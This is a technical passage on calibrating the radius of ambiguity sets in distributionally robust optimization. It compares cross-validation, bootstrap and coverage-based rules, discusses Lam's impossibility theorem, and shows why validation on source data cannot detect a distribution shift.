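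The table compares the rules for this firm, using 500 observed prices and 90% targets. The figures use a normal approximation for sample means. The batch rule has a large separate supply of validation prices. The last column gives the average loss in expected profit as a share of the best attainable profit, which is 0.5.

| Rule | Average radius | Reliability | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation, costs averaged | 0 | 50% | 0.07% |
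| Five-fold cross-validation, radii averaged | 0.026 | 82% | 0.14% |
| Holdout, 80% for training | 0.026 | 75% | 0.21% |
| Smallest radius with a 90% reliable certificate | 0.033 | 90% | 0.18% |
| Bootstrap | 0.072 | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Coverage | 0.11 | over 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Batches of ten | 0.23 | over 99.9% | 5.5% |

Tuning the radius for cost gives an unreliable certificate, even though the firm sells at prices from the source distribution. At a radius of zero, the certificate fails whenever the sample mean is above the true mean, which is the case in half of all datasets. Making the certificate 90% reliable costs the firm about a tenth of a percent of its profit. The batch rule gives a larger radius than coverage does, so a radius selected on held-out data is not necessarily small.

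### The simulated portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested their procedures on a simulated market of ten assets, in which they could compute the true objective value of every portfolio. The return on each asset is the sum of a shock common to all ten and an asset-specific shock, both normally distributed. The asset-specific shock has a mean of 3% for asset 1, 6% for asset 2 and so on up to 30% for asset 10, and its spread grows in the same way, from 2.5% to 25%. The investor may not sell short and minimizes the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses.

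They first varied the radius for samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, drawing 200 datasets of each size. As the radius grew, the portfolio approached equal weights of 10% in each asset. They proved that this must happen for a broad class of Wasserstein distances. When almost any distribution is possible, the investor has no reason to prefer one asset to another. The average out-of-sample cost fell as the radius rose from zero to a critical value, then increased.

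Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it rose sharply toward 100% near the critical value. A single radius could therefore give both a low average cost and a nearly reliable certificate, unlike in the production example, where the radius with the lowest average cost is zero and its reliability is only 50%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically, so it may not extend to other problems.

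An investor has one dataset and must select a radius from it. The experiment used 28 candidate radii: zero, and one to nine times each of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A finer or wider grid made little difference. When the holdout method chose the radius, the robust portfolios tended to have lower out-of-sample costs than the portfolios from empirical optimization. They also tended to do better than those from an earlier robust method based on a goodness-of-fit test, with its size parameter also tuned by holdout.

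Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the radii from the folds, reduced the cost slightly further and made the certificates considerably more reliable, but took five times as much computation. The calculation for the single-good firm gives the same ranking. With the holdout method, the firm's output is the lower of the training mean and the validation mean, so the certificate fails only when both exceed the true mean, which happens with probability one quarter. Averaging over five folds makes the radius vary less and lowers the failure rate to about 18%.

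As a benchmark, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also found the best radius for each dataset using 200,000 fresh draws from the source distribution. No method of choosing among the same candidate radii can achieve a lower out-of-sample cost. But even this radius could leave the certificate less reliable than an investor might want, so poor tuning does not fully explain the loss of reliability. The radius that minimizes cost corrects the choice of portfolio, but a dataset that needs little such correction may still give too favorable an estimate of the portfolio's cost.

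They then used the bootstrap with 50 resamples to aim for reliabilities of 90% and 75%. The reliability of the robust portfolios' certificates noticeably exceeded both targets. They also gave empirical optimization a certificate by adding a constant, chosen by a similar bootstrap, to its in-sample cost, and its reliability came close to the targets. They suggest that dependence between the resamples may bias the robust radii upward. Noise in the validation averages, which inflates the firm's radius, may also contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation because it should affect the added constant too.

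### Rates and a lower bound on the gap

The selected radii, whether chosen for cost or for reliability, all fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N. When the data increase a hundredfold, they shrink by a factor of about 10, while the coverage radius for ten assets shrinks by a factor of 1.6. The ratio of the coverage radius to the selected radii therefore grows about sixfold, regardless of the constants in the guarantee.

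These rates do not show how large the gap is at any particular sample size. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn plot the selected radii but do not compute a guarantee radius for comparison. Their conclusion that the theoretical rate is too pessimistic in practice is about how fast the radii shrink as the sample grows.

The description of the market gives a lower limit on the gap. As in the ten-good example, a coverage radius must be at least the average distance from a new return vector to the nearest observation, which the experiment measures by adding up the absolute differences over the ten assets. If the stated spreads are taken as standard deviations, which gives the lowest limit, the minimum is 0.43 with 30 observations, 0.34 with 300 and 0.27 with 3,000. The largest candidate radius in the experiment was 0.9. If the average validated radius fell tenfold between 30 and 3,000 observations, it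 was at most about 0.09 with 3,000, a third of the smallest radius that could provide coverage. The coverage radius may be much more than three times the validated one, because the constants in the guarantee increase it and the validated radius may have started well below 0.9.

The radii from the newer guarantees also shrink as 1/√N, so the rates imply that they differ from cross-validated radii by at most a constant factor. This factor can be large with the constants of a general theorem, but it is small for the single-good firm, where the averaged cross-validation radius is 0.026 and the smallest radius with a 90% reliable certificate is 0.033.

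The 1/√N decline is consistent with the ten-good example, in which the best radius is of order 1/N, because that example uses one radius for all datasets, whereas Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose a radius for each dataset and then average. For the single-good firm, the best radius for a given dataset is the amount by which the sample mean exceeds the true mean, or zero if it does not. This averages 0.4 standard errors, which is of order 1/√N, even though the best single radius for all datasets is zero. An average of selected radii can therefore indicate more need for robustness than the average cost does.

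Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn ran a related experiment without a decision to optimize. They took already chosen portfolios and bounded the probability that each would beat the three riskiest assets at once. In each fold, they picked the smallest radius at which the upper bound was at least the frequency in the validation data, then averaged the radii over the folds. These radii fell faster with N than those for choosing a portfolio. They conjecture that this is because the ball only has to compensate for noise here, since there is no optimizer's curse to correct.

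### Tuned radii in applied work

Applied researchers often tune the radius because the coverage formula is impractical at the scale of their problems. Shehadeh (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Approaches for a Stochastic Mobile Facility Fleet Sizing, Routing*, plans fleets of mobile facilities, such as clinics, that travel between locations to meet uncertain demand. A problem with 25 customers and ten periods has 250 uncertain demands, so halving the coverage radius would take 2²⁵⁰ times as much data. Shehadeh works with samples of 10 and 50 observations and instead uses cross-validation to estimate the radius with the lowest out-of-sample cost.

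Shehadeh motivates the Wasserstein ball partly by its high probability of containing the true distribution and its out-of-sample guarantee. Tuning the radius for cost does not ensure that it is large enough for either. A user who also wants the guarantee would have to establish it separately, for example by testing the certificate on data not used for tuning.

Tuning can also be slow when each robust problem is hard to solve. In Shehadeh's experiments, the Wasserstein model with 250 demands and 50 observations took an average of 1,725 seconds to solve in the slowest setting. At that speed, five-fold cross-validation over the 28 candidate radii of the portfolio experiment would mean solving 140 problems, which would take about 67 hours. A coarser grid or a single holdout split would take less time but make the selected radius less accurate.

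*On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, 2020) tunes the radius in problems with a chance constraint, which must hold with at least a given probability under every distribution in the ball. In one example, a knapsack problem with 20 items and ten capacity limits of uncertain tightness, the selection must respect all the limits with 95% probability. Xie's reformulation lets the worst-case distribution put probability on any outcome, even an impossible one. This makes the problem easier to solve but the constraint more conservative, so Xie recommends cross-validating the radius to compensate.

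A chance constraint is sensitive to the radius. Xie shows that the robust constraint is equivalent to a safety margin. Among the 5% of observations closest to breaking a limit, the average distance to a violation must be at least the radius divided by 0.05, so a radius of 0.02 requires an average margin of 0.4. In one test problem with 1,000 observations, doubling the radius from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the value of the best selection from 54.9 to 54.0. Validation cannot choose the radius with the best objective value here, because a radius of zero always permits the most valuable selection. It has to check on held-out data whether the selection stays within the limits often enough.

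*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport* applies its certificate test to a utility in Indianapolis that prepares for power outages of uncertain length. Every month from January 2017 to August 2024, the model sets an amount of resources for each substation, using a radius equal to a baseline value times a multiplier between 0 and 8. The test checks how often the certificates of the preceding 12 months were at least as high as the average costs that followed, with a target of 90%. If they held in 80% of cases, the multiplier rises by 1. If they held in every case, it falls by 0.11. The radius therefore grows faster after a run of failures than it shrinks after a run of successes.

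This rule uses outcomes that were not available when the decisions were made, so it can adjust after conditions change. The adjustment has a drawback when the center of the ball is out of date. With a prediction model fitted to data from 2014 to 2016 and never updated, the ordinary Wasserstein decisions became increasingly conservative over the years. For most of the period, updating the center kept the decisions closer to those that would have been best in hindsight.

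### Fifty months of industry returns

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, compute tuned and confidence-based robustness parameters for the same dataset. They replace the ball with a penalty. For a decision x with reward f(x, Y), they solve

maximize over x: the minimum over Q of E_Q[f(x, Y)] + D(Q)/δ,

where Q reweights the observations and D(Q) is its relative entropy from the empirical distribution. At δ = 0 the penalty is infinite and the result is empirical optimization. Raising δ makes unfavorable reweightings cheaper and the decision more cautious. In their portfolio problem, each divergence ball has a matching δ that gives the same decision, so they can place tuned values and confidence levels on one scale.

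Their data are monthly returns on ten American industry portfolios from April 1968 to June 1972, which they treat as 50 observations. They chose this small sample so that the estimated distribution of the ten returns would be very uncertain. The investor's utility is −exp(−return), the positions add up to 1, and each lies between −1 and 1.

To tune δ, Gotoh and colleagues drew 50 bootstrap datasets and computed a robust portfolio from each at a range of δ values. They then calculated the mean and variance of every portfolio's utility on the original data. Averaging the means and combining the variances gives an estimate of the out-of-sample mean and variance at each δ. They checked that this procedure recovers the trade-off between mean and variance in a separate inventory simulation with a known demand distribution. The shape of the estimated curve became closer to that of the true out-of-sample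 curve as the sample grew from 10 to 50 observations.

In the portfolio problem, the mean utility was highest at δ = 0, so an investor who tuned for the mean alone would choose no robustness. But at δ = 3, the estimated variance was 42% lower than under empirical optimization, while the expected utility was only 0.07% lower. Gotoh and colleagues consider values between 2 and 5 reasonable, since beyond 5 each further reduction in variance requires a larger loss of utility.

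They then calculated the values that correspond to relative-entropy balls with standard confidence levels, which were 55 for 90% confidence, 58 for 95% and 63 for 99%. Even the lowest is 11 times the largest value they favor. They object that such confidence levels ignore the data and the objective, and that there is no reason to expect them to produce good decisions on new data.

The three values are close together because the ball has to allow for errors in 50 weights. Under the chi-square approximation with 49 degrees of freedom, the 90th and 99th percentiles are 62 and 75, a difference of only 21%. The approximation is crude with one observation per weight, but it explains why lowering the confidence level from 99% to 90% makes the portfolio only slightly less conservative.

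Much of the gap comes from requiring the ball to cover the true distribution. To bound the mean utility of a single portfolio with 95% confidence, the 95th percentile, 66, can be replaced by 2.71, as in the relaxed calibration of divergence balls. For a small ball, the corresponding δ is about √(2.71/50) divided by the standard deviation of monthly utility. A standard deviation between 4% and 8% gives a δ between 3 and 6, which overlaps with the range that Gotoh and colleagues favor. This estimate does not account for the investor having chosen the portfolio from many, so a full guarantee would need a larger value. Still, it suggests that the value needed for a guarantee about the decision's own reward can be close to a sensible tuned value, even when the value needed for a guarantee about the whole distribution is far from it.

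Gotoh and colleagues tested the portfolios on three later periods of about 50 months each, covering July 1972 to March 1985. In all three, more robust portfolios had lower mean utility and lower variance. The portfolios based on confidence levels had low variance but substantially lower expected utility. Tuning for the mean had chosen δ = 0, which also gave the highest mean in every later period. Three periods in one country's stock market are a small test, and returns in those years may not have followed the earlier distribution.

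Tuning sometimes selects a robust solution. Gotoh and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to data on 569 breast tumors, where the reward is the log-likelihood of the diagnoses. The mean log-likelihood over bootstrap samples was highest at δ = 0.2, so an analyst tuning for the mean would choose that value. It was 1.1% better there than under empirical optimization, and its variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the log-likelihood was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

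## Why validation on source data favors little robustness

When Gotoh and colleagues tuned for average reward, they chose no robustness for the portfolio data and a small amount for the tumor data. Both results fit a general pattern. Validation ranks radii by average out-of-sample loss, and in large samples robustness can barely lower that average, although it can greatly reduce how much the loss varies across outcomes.

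### What the validation score estimates

K-fold cross-validation scores decisions that are each made from a share 1 − 1/K of the data. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected cost of a decision made from a sample of that size, as Iyengar, Lam and Wang explain in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024). With 500 observations and five folds, the analyst estimates the average out-of-sample cost of robust decisions based on 400 observations and looks for the radius that minimizes it.

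Tuning fits decisions to only part of the data, but the final decision usually uses all of it, so the selected radius is slightly too large. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) tunes the radius this way for problems in which a regression first predicts the uncertain quantity. If the best radius is proportional to 1/N, the best one for 400 observations is 1.25 times the best one for 500. If it is proportional to 1/√N, the ratio is 1.12.

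For the single-good firm, the minimizing radius follows from a short calculation. If the price has mean μ and variance σ², the average out-of-sample cost at radius r is

−μ²/2 + σ²/(2N) + r²/2,

provided the output stays above zero. The first term is the lowest attainable cost, the second comes from sampling error in the mean price, and the third is the price of robustness. A radius of zero minimizes the sum at every sample size.

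### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that smooth problems in general behave much like the firm's. The theorem is about the excess cost of a decision, the amount by which its true cost exceeds the lowest attainable one. For a single decision variable and a small radius, the robust decision differs from the optimum by approximately

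e + rk,

where e is the sampling error of empirical optimization and k is the rate at which the decision moves as the radius grows. For the firm, e = m − μ and k = −1. Near the optimum, the expected cost is approximately quadratic with some curvature h, so the excess cost is

(h/2)(e + rk)² = (h/2)e² + (h/2)r²k² + hrke.

The first term on the right is the excess cost of empirical optimization. The second is a bias, which is always positive. The third averages zero, because in large samples e is approximately normal around zero, so an error of a given size is equally likely to have either sign. Robustness helps in datasets where it offsets the error and hurts in those where it adds to it, and we cannot tell from the data which case applies.

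Since e is of order 1/√N, the outcome depends on how quickly the radius shrinks:

- If it shrinks faster than 1/√N, the two added terms become negligible and the robust decision performs the same as the empirical one.
- If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates and the robust decision is worse.
- If it is proportional to 1/√N, all three terms are of order 1/N, so robustness adds a fixed bias and extra variability.

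A robust decision never has a lower average excess cost than the non-robust one to first order (terms of order 1/N). The same holds for the average of any increasing convex function of the excess cost, such as its square, so robustness does not help even a decision-maker who especially dislikes large errors. Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance. For the firm, a radius of one standard error of the mean price doubles the average excess cost and triples its variance.

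Lam applies the theorem to Wasserstein balls, to divergence balls (where the decision moves with the square root of the radius) and to explicit penalties on the decision. The theorem also holds for constrained problems if the same constraints eventually bind at the robust decision as at the optimum. When the cost is a negative log-likelihood, the theorem parallels the classical result that no nearly unbiased estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood in large samples.

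Gains smaller than 1/N remain possible. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients, can always lower the mean squared error if the analyst knows the right penalty. Lam explains that this is consistent with the theorem because the gain is of order 1/N², while the penalty adds fluctuations of order 1/N^1.5 to the excess cost.

For example, the ten-good firm's best radius of 0.95/N lowers the average excess cost by 0.45/N². With 1,000 observations, the saving is 0.03% of the excess cost, and the standard deviation of the added fluctuations is 38 times the saving.

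### How much depends on the theorem's conditions

The theorem requires the radius to shrink to zero, but robustness does no better on source data without this condition. If the firm keeps r = 0.3 indefinitely, its excess cost approaches 0.045, while that of empirical optimization approaches zero. A lasting shift can require such a radius, but on a large validation sample from the source distribution, the radius will only increase the measured cost.

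Smoothness matters more. Lam notes that in some problems without it, the excess cost of empirical optimization falls only as 1/√N, and a chi-square divergence ball can restore the faster 1/N rate in certain examples. A kink in the cost of a single outcome doesn't by itself create such a problem, because the expected cost can still be smooth. For example, the newsvendor's cost has a kink where demand equals the order, but the expected cost is smooth if demand has a positive, continuous density there.

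The theorem also assumes a fixed number of decision variables and a large sample. In small samples, the approximations behind it can fail. Lam points to inventory problems in which operational statistics beats empirical optimization at every sample size and for every value of the unknown demand parameter. This method uses the known form of the demand distribution to search a wider class of ordering rules.

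Finally, the theorem ranks decisions by their true expected cost. Lam accepts that when the stakes are high, a decision-maker may instead want a reliable upper bound on the cost, which is what a certificate is for. A robust problem can give a better bound without giving a better decision.

### A small change in the mean and a large change in the variance

Gotoh and colleagues ask what robustness does to the whole distribution of rewards on new data. With their relative-entropy penalty and a small robustness parameter δ, the main changes compared with empirical optimization are

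change in mean reward ≈ −Bδ²/2 + ρδ/(2N),

change in variance of reward ≈ −2Bδ.

With a single decision variable, B is the squared covariance between the reward and its derivative with respect to the decision, divided by the curvature of the expected reward. It is positive unless that covariance is zero. A small step away from the maximum of the expected reward lowers the expected reward only in proportion to δ², because it is flat there. The variance is generally not flat at that point, and the same step reduces it in proportion to δ.

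Suppose the single-good firm has ample data and prices are uniform between 0 and 2. Setting δ = 0.3 lowers its output from 1 to about 0.91. This reduces expected profit by 0.8% and the variance of profit by 17%.

The remaining term, ρδ/(2N), explains why a positive δ sometimes wins on the mean as well. Sampling error makes the decision fluctuate around its target, and with a concave reward these fluctuations lower the average. Robustness can dampen or amplify this loss, so ρ can have either sign. If ρ is negative, the mean is highest at δ = 0. If it is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives

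best δ for the mean = ρ/(2BN),

and the improvement is ρ²/(8BN²). This agrees with Lam's finding that any gain in the average is of a smaller order than 1/N.

For the firm, ρ is positive and the formula gives δ = 1/N, or 0.002 with 500 observations. This lowers the variance by only 0.1%. An analyst who tunes δ for the mean therefore chooses almost the same output as empirical optimization, even though a δ 150 times as large would remove a sixth of the variance while lowering expected profit by less than 1%.

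The logistic regression on 569 tumors shows the same pattern, with a 1.1% gain in the mean and a 33% fall in the variance at δ = 0.2. Gotoh and colleagues estimated these figures from 25 bootstrap samples, using ten measurements per tumor. They also fitted a model with three measurements to 285 of the cases and tested it on the other 284. The values of δ identified from the bootstrap estimates again performed well on the unseen half.

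They propose choosing δ as they did for the industry portfolios, from the mean-variance frontier, which plots the estimated mean against the estimated variance at each δ. The choice requires judgment because the frontier does not determine how much mean reward a given reduction in variance is worth. The expansion also applies only to small δ. For large δ, they rely on experiments, in which the reductions in variance level off while the losses in the mean accelerate.

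Lam objects that any aversion to risk should already be part of the cost function. If a firm uses the same decision many times, the variance of its average cost is the variance of a single cost divided by the number of uses, so this variance soon becomes unimportant. This argument is strong when future outcomes come from the source distribution.

It is weaker when the distribution itself may change, because a change in the expected cost does not average out over repeated use. Gotoh and colleagues treat the variance mainly as a measure of how sensitive the expected cost is to such changes. The worst reweighting in a small relative-entropy ball lowers the expected reward by an amount proportional to its standard deviation. The 33% reduction in variance in the tumor example therefore makes the model's average log-likelihood about 18% less sensitive to such reweightings. A validation score based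 on the mean does not reflect this improvement.

### Where a positive radius lowers the average cost

In the simulated ten-asset market of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, positive radii did lower the average cost. Their smallest samples had only 30 observations, so the average of the worst 20% of losses depended on just six of them. This makes the estimate noisy, and 30 observations are far from the large samples that Lam's theorem assumes.

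What matters is how large the sampling error is compared with the quantity that the analyst is trying to estimate. Consider a firm with many goods, each with the quadratic production cost of the earlier examples. Let S be the squared length of the vector of true mean prices, and let V be the total sampling variance of the observed means. Multiplying the observed means by the best constant, S/(S + V), reduces the average excess cost by a share

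V/(S + V).

A Wasserstein ball has nearly the same effect when there are many goods, because it shortens the vector by a fixed length and the observed vector's length hardly varies between datasets. In the ten-good example with 1,000 observations, S is 10 and V is 0.0033, so the saving is 0.03%. If V were as large as S, the best radius would halve the excess cost. Lam's theorem excludes this case because it keeps the number of goods fixed as the sample grows, so V goes to zero.

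Regression benefits in the same way, through a link with norm regularization, the practice of penalizing large coefficients. With squared errors and a ball that limits the root-mean-square movement of the predictors to r, the robust problem has the same solution as

minimize over θ: root-mean-square error on the data + r‖θ‖,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. The radius is simply the weight of the penalty. Wu and colleagues prove exact links of this kind for many losses in regression and classification, and show that no loss outside the family they identify has one. When a positive radius improves such a model, the reason may be the usual benefit of shrinking noisy coefficients, even if the source distribution never changes. Blanchet and colleagues use the link with more predictors than observations, where ordinary least squares generally has many solutions that fit the data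 perfectly.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022) calculate the best radius when the number of predictors d and the number of observations grow together at a fixed ratio. They assume independent, normally distributed predictors and a linear relationship with noise. The squared estimation error divided by d then converges to a fixed number, which they obtain from an optimization problem with at most four scalar variables. The radius appears explicitly in that problem, so they can compare radii without fitting a model for each one. The calculation requires knowing the noise distribution and the typical size of the true coefficients.

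Their main numerical example has 0.8 predictors per observation and a noise variance of 0.1, and about 90% of the true coefficients are zero. Simulations with as few as 500 predictors closely followed the predicted error curves. In this design, the scaled estimation error equals the excess squared prediction error. A separate calculation for squared losses gives a value for this error of 0.40 for ordinary least squares and 0.19 at the best radius.

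That radius is about 0.43/√N, or 0.017 with 500 predictors and 625 observations, while a typical vector of predictors has length 1. So a radius can halve the excess error even when it is very small compared with the data. In a later version of the paper, Aolaritei and colleagues report that their calculated optimal radius agrees with the one cross-validation selects. Validation can find the right amount of robustness when robustness improves performance on the source distribution.

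### Costs that do not respond to the radius

If demand may take any real value, the newsvendor's order is the same at every Wasserstein radius, because the steepest slope of the cost in demand is the larger of the unit costs of shortage and surplus, whatever the order. The rate k in Lam's expansion is therefore zero. This violates one of the theorem's conditions, but robustness still cannot improve the decision, because the robust and empirical decisions are identical. The same happens when an analyst estimates a single number under absolute error, because the steepest slope is always 1.

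Other ambiguity sets do change the order. Gotoh and colleagues simulate a seller who pays 2 per unit and earns 30 per unit sold. Demand is exponential, with a mean of 10 with probability 0.7 and a mean of 100 otherwise. Expected profit is highest at an order of about 150. Reducing the order to 125 lowers expected profit by 1.2% and the variance of profit by 22%. A relative-entropy penalty lowers the order by giving more weight to low demand. A Wasserstein ball that squares distances also lowers it, because its penalty depends approximately on the root-mean-square slope of profit with respect to demand. That slope is 30 when demand is below the order and 0 when it is above, so a larger order increases the penalty.

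A flat validation curve can therefore mean that the chosen ball does not affect the decision, even when a more cautious decision would be worth considering. The certificate still depends on the radius. In this example, with the ordinary Wasserstein distance and unrestricted demand, the guaranteed profit falls by 30 for every unit of radius. An analyst can select a radius for its reliability, but this will not change the order.

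### Noise in the validation score

Differences of order 1/N or 1/N² are hard to measure with averages whose errors are of order 1/√N. When the single-good firm with uniform prices makes one unit, the average cost over 500 observations has a standard error of 0.026. The average excess cost of empirical optimization is 0.00033, almost 80 times smaller.

Scoring all radii on the same observations removes much of this noise, but not all of it. Suppose the firm uses 400 observations for training and 100 for validation. Compared with a radius of zero, a radius r raises the average cost by r²/2. The measured difference is

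r²/2 − r(training mean − validation mean).

The noise in the second term is larger than the true difference for any radius below 0.13, which is about the firm's coverage radius. The best single radius is zero, so the holdout method selects a positive radius here only by chance. Averaging costs over five equal folds avoids the problem, but only because this firm's output is a linear function of the sample mean.

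Iyengar and colleagues examine whether K-fold cross-validation is the best way to estimate a procedure's out-of-sample cost. They compare it with the plug-in estimate, which reuses the training data, and with leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one observation at a time. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, and the K-fold estimate is too high because its decisions come from smaller samples. For models with a fixed number of parameters, both biases are of order 1/N and the leave-one-out bias is smaller still, so all three are negligible compared with the noise.

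In a simulated portfolio problem with 2,400 observations, 90% confidence intervals for the true cost of empirical optimization contained that cost in 90% of 500 repetitions with the plug-in method, 91% with five-fold cross-validation and 92% with leave-one-out. The methods differ more for flexible models that learn slowly, because these lose more from a smaller training set. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, coverage with 9,600 observations was 85% for the plug-in intervals, 42% for five-fold and 90% for leave-one-out.

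Despite these results, the plug-in estimate is unsuitable for choosing a radius. Empirical optimization already minimizes the average cost on the training data, so the estimate can never favor a radius that changes the decision. Choosing a radius requires accurate estimates of the differences between candidates, and a bias common to all of them does no harm. Iyengar and colleagues stress that evaluating a decision differs from selecting one, and note that K-fold cross-validation can outperform the plug-in estimate when tuning ridge and Lasso penalties. They regard the general relationship between evaluation and selection as an open question. Their theory also assumes a fixed number of variables, whereas the largest gains from a positive radius on source data arise when that number is comparable to the sample size.

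## Why validation on source data cannot detect a shift

Validation can find the right amount of robustness for the source distribution but not for a shift, because held-out source data have the same distribution whatever the target turns out to be. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In-distribution validation computes the radius from source data alone.
2. Two target distributions can be compatible with the same source data and still require different radii.
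3. Therefore, no such rule can choose a nearly optimal radius for both.

### The production example under a shift

Suppose the price of the firm's good is either 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The firm has observed 100 prices. By the time it sells, the mean price has fallen by s to 1 − s (a negative s is a rise). The best output is then also 1 − s.

The robust output m − r differs from the best one by (m − 1) + (s − r). The sampling error m − 1 averages zero and has a variance of 1/100. The expected excess cost is half the average squared difference, or

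((s − r)² + 0.01)/2.

| Target mean price | Excess cost at r = 0 | Excess cost at r = 0.3 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 (fall of 0.4) | 0.085 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 (rise of 0.4) | 0.085 | 0.25 | 0 |

Held-out source prices have a mean of 1, so validation compares the radii as if there were no shift, even when the firm will sell at a mean price of 0.6 or 1.4. Five-fold cross-validation with averaged costs selects r = 0 in practically every dataset, whether the mean price later falls, stays the same or rises. That is the best choice if the mean price stays the same or rises, but if it falls to 0.6, the excess cost is 8.5 times as high as with r = 0.3.

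Without a shift, a radius r adds r²/2 to the expected cost, and the firm can estimate this amount more precisely as it collects more source data. If the mean price falls by s, the benefit of the radius is sr − r²/2. Validation on source data leaves out this benefit because it depends on s. For example, a radius of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the expected cost without a shift and saves 0.035 if the mean price falls by 0.4.

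*K*-fold cross-validation on source data therefore gives a biased estimate of the target cost, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes for covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the outcome does not. A bias that was the same for every radius would not affect the choice between them, but here a fall of s adds sx to the cost of making x units, so cross-validation underestimates the cost of large outputs more than that of small ones.

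Small differences in validation scores can thus accompany large differences in target cost. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where a training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment.

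### Two targets and one dataset

A more sophisticated use of the same data would not solve the problem. Suppose the firm knows that the target mean will be either 0.6 or 1.4, but not which. For an output x, the two excess costs are (x − 0.6)²/2 and (x − 1.4)²/2. Their sum is at least 0.16, so one of them is at least 0.08. The bound holds for any rule that chooses x from the source data, even with unlimited data, and it holds in expectation if the rule is randomized. In general, if two possible target means differ by D, every such rule has an expected excess cost of at least D²/8 under one of them.

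The conflict also arises when the only alternatives are no shift and a fall of 0.4. A firm that knew which to expect would choose a radius of 0 or 0.4 and have an excess cost of 0.005. The best compromise, a radius of 0.2, has an excess cost of 0.025 in both cases.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a similar result for prediction. Suppose some inputs occur under the target distribution but never under the source. With two possible labels, we can construct two labeling rules that assign opposite labels to these inputs and agree on all others. The two rules produce identical source data, so a learner returns the same predictor for both. Each of its predictions on these inputs is wrong under exactly one rule. If these inputs make up 20% of the target distribution, the predictor's target error is at least 10% under one of the rules.

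The shift in the firm's problem adds no new outcomes, because the firm's prices are 0 or 2 under every distribution in the table and only their probabilities change.

Unlabeled target data alone do not remove the difficulty. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews theorems about learners that have labeled source data and unlabeled target data. Such a learner's error can exceed one half with high probability, even if the relation between inputs and labels is the same in the source and the target and the two input distributions are close by the theory's measure. The learner also needs some predictor in its class to be accurate on both distributions, and source data alone cannot establish that one exists.

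These limits apply to every rule that uses only source data, including guarantee-based radii. Validation differs because it is designed to find the radius that performs best when there is no shift, so protection against a shift is lost whenever it would raise the loss on the source distribution.

### Where the premises fail

Analysts sometimes build outside knowledge into the list of candidate radii. If the firm considers only radii of 0.3 and 0.5, validation selects 0.3, and the protection against a fall comes entirely from the list. Other procedures use data from the target itself, as the Indianapolis utility did when it adjusted its radius using the outage costs that followed its earlier decisions. The argument does not apply to such rules, but they can respond only after conditions have begun to change.

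Not every shift requires a different radius. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) distinguishes shifts that change the best decision from shifts that don't. If the cost of every decision rises by the same percentage, the best decision stays the same. But if the current decision's cost stays the same while another's falls below it, the best decision changes. A decision-maker who watches only realized costs would react to the first shift and miss the second.

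In the production example, the best output depends only on the mean price. If the price became 1 every time instead of 0 or 2, the target would lie at a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the source, but the best output would still be one unit, which a radius of 0 already gives. When the mean falls to 0.6, the target lies only 0.4 from the source, but the best radius is 0.4. So even the exact distance between source and target does not always determine the best radius.

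The argument is also irrelevant when the radius does not affect the decision, as in the newsvendor problem with an ordinary Wasserstein ball. It matters only if the shift changes the best decision and the ball can move the chosen decision toward the new best one.

### Protection from the slack in a guarantee radius

A guarantee radius is usually larger than a validated one, so it often gives some protection against shifts. This protection is incidental, because Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive their coverage radius assuming no shift, and it tends to zero as data accumulate.

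By the triangle inequality, a ball contains every target distribution whose distance from the source is at most

slack = radius − distance(data, source).

It may contain some targets that are further away, if the sampling error happens to be in the same direction as the shift.

For prices between 0 and 2, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% coverage radius of 0.27 with 100 observations. Since the price is always 0 or 2, the distance between the data and the source equals the absolute error in the sample mean. This error averages 0.08, so the average slack is 0.19. The next table shows how the slack changes with the sample size.

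| Observations | Coverage radius | Average slack | Excess cost, no shift | Excess cost, fall of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.0042 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.0004 | 0.070 |

With 100 observations, the radius gives the firm a good result after a fall of 0.4, although the ball usually does not contain the target. With 10,000, the excess cost after the same fall is more than five times as high. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that more source data do not remove a fixed discrepancy between source and target. For this firm, more data make the result worse because they shrink the radius that happened to offset the discrepancy.

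The guarantee of Azizian and colleagues has the same kind of slack, since it covers targets whose squared distance from the source is at most r(r − r_N). At the minimum radius r_N, it covers no shift. If r_N is 0.1, covering a shift of 0.4 requires a radius of about 0.45. As the sample grows, r_N goes to zero, but the required radius falls only to 0.4.

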